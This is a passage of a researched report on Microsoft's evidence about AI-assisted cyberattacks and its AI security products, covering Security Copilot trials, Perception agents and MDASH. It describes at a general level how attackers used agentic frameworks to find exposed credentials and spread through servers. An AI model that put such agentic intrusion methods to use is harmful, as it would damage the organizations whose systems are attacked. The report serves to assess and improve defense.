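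In 2024, Microsoft could see from OpenAI's records what hackers asked a model, but not what they did with the answers. For these attacks, Microsoft's cloud data show what intruders did to customers, but investigators have to work out what part AI played. Microsoft therefore has stronger evidence of real harm than it did in 2024, but somewhat weaker evidence of AI's role.

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reported that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, some much more than others. In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for credentials that applications use to identify themselves. Agents then acted inside the organizations those credentials gave access to. Later that month, Microsoft's *What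 defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the framework: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. All had used it to speed up their "existing workflows".

Attackers have also used other testing tools. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes how AI sped up intrusions into Linux servers. In one intrusion, at an internet service provider, attackers used the testing tool CyberStrikeAI to plant remote-control scripts on three further servers within 13 minutes, as the news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reported. Microsoft found no evidence that the attack was fully autonomous.

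On 21 October, Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote that "a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks" had been under way since early October. On 1 October, the annual report had called the volume of such attacks low. Both statements could be true, since most of the report's data stop in June and ARTEX only came out in 2026. A widely shared tool is also easier for investigators to recognize, so part of the wave may be attacks that Microsoft would earlier have missed or attributed to ordinary scripts. The developer of ARTEX said on 8 October that he would close its source code because of the misuse, but people can still use the copies they already have.

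### Attack times and unpatched flaws

The 2026 report's case for urgency rests largely on speed. Its figures measure quite different intervals.

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| From discovery of a flaw in the wild to weaponization (median) | Under 24 hours |
| From public disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | Single-digit days |
| From starting a container, a packaged program in the cloud, to the first attempt to exploit it (median) | 5.3 hours |
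| From exploiting a web-facing flaw to deploying ransomware (one group's fastest case) | 24 hours |
| Finding credentials, spreading through a network and removing data | From days to minutes |

Weaponization means turning knowledge of a flaw into a working attack. A median under 24 hours means that at least half the flaws in the data took less than a day to weaponize. The figure can't include flaws that nobody weaponized, which are probably the great majority. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited. Nearly 40,000 flaws were published in the first half of 2026, according to the report's web summary (Microsoft, 2026). "Discovery in the wild" may also mean that someone noticed a flaw because attackers were already using it, in which case a short delay is to be expected.

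These times don't isolate the effect of AI, because a fast attack may come from an agent, an ordinary script or a well-prepared criminal. Only the last row describes a change that Microsoft attributes directly to AI. Coker gives this change as "days to minutes", while the web summary describes portions of the attack chain shrinking from days to seconds. The two versions can differ sixtyfold, so it is safer to treat them as describing a trend than as measurements.

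Intruders got in through phishing in 23 percent of incidents in the 2026 reporting year, up from 7 percent in 2025, and through attacks on public-facing applications in 24 percent, up from 15 percent. AI could have contributed to both increases by writing better lures and finding more flaws, but data on entry methods don't show whether intruders used it.

Some of the rise in phishing may also come from a change in how incidents were classified. Other social engineering fell from 15 to 7 percent, so the two categories together rose only from 22 to 30 percent, while phishing alone roughly tripled. For what should be the same twelve months, the previous edition had given 6 percent for phishing and 10 percent for other social engineering, not 7 and 15. Microsoft seems to have changed its categories or its data between editions, which makes the year-on-year comparison less reliable.

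Microsoft forecasts that the number of known but unpatched flaws will rise sharply in the years ahead before it eventually falls. This backlog grows whenever people and AI find flaws faster than organizations repair them, even if repair is speeding up too. Microsoft estimates that a record 72,000 flaws will be published in 2026. At the first half's pace, the total would be nearly 80,000, so if anything the estimate looks low.

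Attackers benefit first because they need only one useful flaw, while a defender has to install fixes on every machine. Microsoft's Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, points out that a patch also helps attackers by showing where the flaw was, and AI makes it quicker to work backward from the patch to an attack. An organization that waits a month to install an update therefore takes a bigger risk than it used to.

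The later decline that Microsoft forecasts depends on defenders using AI to remove old flaws faster than new software adds them. That could happen, since repairs last, but programmers are also using AI to write much more code. The forecast gives neither a peak nor a date, so it will be hard to prove wrong for several years.

Microsoft advises investing in AI-based defenses that can match attackers' speed, but its own cases support older measures at least as much. The intrusions resembling JADEPUFFER began with software that had known flaws, and the ConnectWise attackers exploited a backup application with extensive privileges. Microsoft wrote that most of the weaknesses its testers exploit in identity systems have "nothing to do with AI" and come down to "too much standing access, too loosely enforced".

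## Security Copilot and Perception as a test of AI-powered defense

Microsoft's advice to meet AI attacks with AI defenses is also a long-standing sales pitch. In March 2023, almost a year before it reported on any hacker's chatbot account, the company announced Security Copilot, an LLM assistant for security staff. Microsoft said the odds were stacked against defenders and presented AI as a way to improve them. In July 2026, Microsoft vice president David Weston told an audience that "you need agents to fight agents", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

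Microsoft argues that AI can make up for a shortage of security workers by reading defenders' data in time to act on it. In its February 2024 briefing, the company cited an estimate that the world needed roughly 4 million more of these workers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft report claims US opponents are gearing up for an AI war*. Microsoft also says defenders have data that attackers lack. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, cite the company's telemetry and its long record of real attacks and repairs. To show how little time defenders have, Microsoft (2026) compared a phishing campaign that had taken about fourteen days with similar activity a year later that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

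Attackers can use AI too, so Microsoft needs to show that defenders gain more from it. The best reason to think they do is that defenders have better data, because an intruder has to explore a network that its owner could already have mapped. But three years after the announcement, Microsoft employee Alex_Zold (2026) wrote in *Enterprise Cybersecurity in the Age of AI*, a post on a Microsoft blog, that AI-enabled attacks had "dramatically" widened the imbalance in attackers' favor.

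### How Security Copilot handles an incident

An organization's security software records sign-ins, emails and activity on devices. It raises an alert when something looks suspicious and groups related alerts into an incident, such as a suspected takeover of an executive's mailbox. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) explains that, without AI, an analyst has to investigate each piece of an incident separately. Security Copilot gathers the pieces and uses a language model to write a readable summary, but it can summarize an incident only if the software has raised an alert. It can also explain what a malicious script does, turn a question in plain English into a search of the logs, look up what is known about an attacker, and suggest a response, though the analyst decides what to do.

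Microsoft made Security Copilot generally available in April 2024 at $4 an hour for each Security Compute Unit, its measure of computing capacity. One unit running all year cost about $35,000. In November 2025 Microsoft announced it would include Security Copilot in Microsoft 365 E5, its top business subscription, with 400 units a month for every 1,000 users. *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey that found about half of enterprises buying or piloting Security Copilot. This is weak evidence that the product works, because by then many customers were getting it with a subscription they already had.

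### The trials

Microsoft has better evidence of how well Security Copilot works than its sales figures. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Microsoft researchers randomly gave half the participants Security Copilot and the other half the same security software without it. All participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, answered multiple-choice questions about scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary. The researchers tested novices in October 2023 and experienced professionals that winter.

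In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) used a similar design with freelancers, who worked out why users couldn't sign in and why devices broke company rules. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested an agent that suggests rules for who may access what.

| Trial | Participants | Gain in accuracy | Time saved at equal accuracy |
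|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | 35% | 26% |
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 security professionals | 7% | 23% |
| Bono and Xu | 181 IT administrators | 35% | 30% |
| Bono and colleagues | 162 identity administrators | 48% | 43% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the tools caused these gains. Bono and Xu let all participants use other AI tools, and a quarter of the control group did, mostly ChatGPT. Their result therefore measures what Security Copilot adds for people who could already use a chatbot.

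The time savings are estimates of how much longer unaided participants would have needed to do equally well. Novices without Copilot finished only about 5 minutes later than those with it, partly because many gave up. The novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes, so customers' own estimates of time saved are somewhat suspect.

The result for professionals matters most for defending large companies, and their gain in accuracy was the smallest. They scored 9.74 points out of 15 with Security Copilot and 9.07 without it. Yet in February 2024, TechRadar reported from Microsoft's briefing that AI made analysts 44 percent more accurate "regardless of expertise level". That figure probably came from an early draft of the paper on the novice trial, which Edelman and colleagues later revised. By then they had also finished testing the professionals.

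A Microsoft marketing document instead cites the professionals' 49 percent higher content score on written summaries. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and an AI grader counted how many of 15 key facts each text contained. The grader had no instructions to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven correct facts and two invented ones would have received the same content score as one with seven correct facts and no errors. This is a serious gap in the test because Copilot can produce false claims.

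Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks closely matched what Copilot could do, and asked whether it was as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". They also gave the professionals none of their usual tools. Professionals took 26 percent longer with Copilot on the questions about how to respond. Microsoft attributes this to Copilot often taking 20 seconds or more to open.

### Emails that nobody checks

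The largest gain came from an agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 analysts judge emails reported by Microsoft employees. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 percent of this gain came from a shorter queue, because the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless and analysts never see them.

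The 6.5-fold gain applies to a set of 93 emails, 11 of them malicious, on which the agent made no mistakes. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, the agent caught about 80 percent of malicious emails, and about 80 percent of the emails it labeled malicious were in fact malicious. At that accuracy, the gain falls to about fivefold, or threefold if malicious emails are more common. Analysts working with the agent would then catch 70 percent of the malicious emails, compared with 79 percent for analysts alone, although the trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason for that difference.

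Bono also deliberately mislabeled some malicious emails as harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46 percent of them, while analysts working without the agent missed 17 percent. He concluded that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared has little benefit, since they will mostly agree with it. Skipping this review saves time, but then nobody catches a malicious email that fools the agent, even though an employee was suspicious enough to report it.

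### Results from live operations

Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, called field experiments the gold standard but cited privacy and the difficulty of measurement as reasons for working in a laboratory. Bono, Grana and Xu came closer to real work with data from Microsoft's customers between March and August 2024. They matched 89 organizations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 that had not, based on industry, country and the Microsoft security products they owned. They compared how much each group's time to resolve incidents had changed, using data on 95,522 incidents.

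In the third month after adoption, Copilot users resolved incidents 30 percent faster relative to the others. They were 3 percent slower in the first month and 13 percent faster in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. The third-month result was barely significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.0487), and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 50 percent. Most alternative versions of the analysis gave similar estimates that were not significant at that level.

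Matching also can't remove every difference between the groups. The researchers note that an organization might use the same budget increase to buy Copilot and hire more analysts. They counted only incidents resolved within 12 hours, which probably leaves out many of the worst intrusions. I think the study makes it somewhat more likely that the laboratory gains carry over to real work, but it can't establish this alone.

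None of these studies measured breaches. Faster work could prevent some, because analysts have far more incidents than they can handle. Bono, Grana and Xu cite an estimate that as many as 67 percent go unresolved. A team that handles a third of its incidents could handle about 43 percent in the same hours if each took 23 percent less time. The extra work could stop an intruder only if the intrusion raised an alert and was among the additional incidents the team handled.

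### AI investigators on their own

Microsoft researchers and academic colleagues have also tested how well models investigate attacks without an analyst. For *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), they simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and kept 57 tables of its security logs. A model starts from one alert and must search the logs to answer a question about another part of the attack. It gets one point for the right answer and partial credit for finding a step towards it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 on 589 questions, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, averaged 0.293. Microsoft uses the test to evaluate Security Copilot, Laura French reported in SC World, but these scores are for the underlying models, not the product.

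Models did much worse without a starting point. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models raw Windows logs of 75,000 to 135,000 records, with no hints, and asked them to mark the malicious events. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8 percent of them on average. The models could follow a lead but rarely found one, which looks like the weakness Edelman and colleagues had worried about. Newer models may well do better, and a commercial product also has detection software to supply the leads.

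Evidence from outside Microsoft is more encouraging about everyday use, though it concerns a different tool. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI companion and worked with it in a security center for more than a year. Analysts became more comfortable trusting it the more they shaped its behavior, and productivity improved. Bono's planted errors are a reason to check this trust against the tool's accuracy.

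### From assistant to agents

Microsoft announced its next system, Project Perception, in July 2026. Security Copilot mostly helps a person work through an incident, while Perception's agents are meant to look for problems and fix them. In Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026), Hayete Gallot, who runs the company's security business, describes three teams of agents. Red agents look for paths an attacker could take, blue agents investigate and decide which risks matter, and green agents make repairs. The teams share a constantly updated map of the customer's devices, accounts and weaknesses, so they don't have to piece it together from raw logs each time.

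The repairs are the most valuable part and the riskiest, since an agent that wrongly isolates a server can itself cause an outage. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) described agents that can write and deploy patches, but the public preview opened on 3 August without autonomous repair, according to Montenegro. He said Microsoft planned to add reversible steps, such as isolating a machine, later in the year and kept riskier ones, such as patching, under human approval. Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that officials gave no specifics on how the agents would carry out fixes. In SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026), Weston said that Microsoft still had to "earn the right" to give its agents more autonomy.

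On 17 November the system became generally available as Microsoft Perception. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reported that the release covered four blue agents and the Recon Agent. Integrations and vulnerability shielding, which protects systems that can't be patched yet, stayed in preview. People still approve critical actions. Microsoft says the Triage Agent can now handle about 80 percent of the alerts in a typical queue, but that figure doesn't measure how often it judges them correctly.

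Microsoft still offers Security Copilot but seems to be making the name less prominent. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools*, wrote that Perception was meant to work with Copilot's chat interface, and Microsoft charges for both in the same compute units. In May 2026, the product menu on Microsoft's security site listed Security Copilot. By December, when Myers (2026) covered that month's announcements there in *What's new in Microsoft Security*, the menu listed Perception instead.

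### What MDASH found

Microsoft's strongest results for AI defense come from the narrower job of finding software flaws before attackers do. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, a system of more than 100 agents that run on several models. Some agents read the code and suggest flaws, others argue for and against each one, and the system then tries to trigger the remaining ones. In May 2026 Microsoft patched 16 Windows flaws that its engineers had found with MDASH, four of them critical. The code had already been heavily reviewed, and the fixes protected customers whether or not they had bought any AI product.

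Microsoft also ran MDASH on an unpublished practice program with 21 planted flaws, and it found all 21 with no false alarms. In old versions of two Windows components, it found 96 percent of 28 known flaws in one and all 7 in the other. Microsoft cautions that these results don't predict how many future flaws the system will find. They may also somewhat overstate its ability, because the team designed the agents by studying past flaws and their patches.

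The most widely quoted score is weaker than it looked. In July Microsoft added MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its first security model, which does up to 90 percent of the work in MDASH and leaves the hardest tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot announced a score of 96 percent on CyberGym, a public test with 1,507 tasks, and put this 12 points above Anthropic's Mythos. In August Suleyman and Gallot removed the 12-point claim and published three scores:

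| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| Any input that crashes the program, even through a different flaw | 96% |
| At least one of several attempts triggers the intended flaw | 90.4% |
| The single attempt the system submits triggers the intended flaw | 86.3% |

The public leaderboard uses the last measure. SiliconANGLE reports Microsoft's figure for Mythos as about 84 percent. If that score used the same rule, the lead is about two points. CyberGym also gives the system a description of each flaw, so it tests whether AI can reproduce a flaw that someone has already found. In an earlier run, when MDASH searched the wrong part of the code, the description was usually vague.

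The claim about cost needs a similar correction. The saving Microsoft reports is relative to its own previous version of MDASH, although it advertises "50% of the cost of leading models". The saving is still useful to a customer who scans code constantly.

Defense also involves more than finding flaws. Montenegro, whose firm advises technology companies, points out that a benchmark can't show outcomes in a customer's own systems, and that many intruders trick people into revealing their login codes without exploiting any software flaw.

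### Selling the defense

In the Associated Press article on the February 2024 report, Gary McGraw, a software security expert and co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why Microsoft didn't build more secure language models instead of selling defensive tools for a problem it was helping to create. Amit Yoran, then chief executive of the security firm Tenable, said that of course bad actors were using these models, and that the decision had been made when Pandora's box was opened.

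Yoran objected to the models being released at all, and Microsoft can't undo the release. McGraw's complaint about where the company puts its effort still applies, because Microsoft profits both from selling AI and from selling protection against its misuse. Safer models from Microsoft and OpenAI would not have stopped attackers from using someone else's, as Forest Blizzard did with Qwen, but that doesn't excuse weaknesses in Microsoft's own products.

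In May and June 2023, Chinese hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, blamed the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. The board found the company's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul, and criticized it for taking months to correct a public statement about how the key had probably been stolen.

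The case is awkward for Microsoft's argument about data. The company had far more data than any customer, yet it learned of the intrusion, which involved a failure of its own security, from the State Department. The department had noticed unusual access to its mailboxes because it paid Microsoft extra for a higher tier of logging, which many other customers lacked. After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to make more of these logs available at no extra cost.

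Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted, and Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to security. The company had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's criticism. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) credits the program with strengthening the company's foundations, partly by using AI to find and fix flaws faster.

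That use of AI is closer to what McGraw had asked for than a subscription is. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) cites Microsoft as saying that its November 2026 update fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 100 in March.
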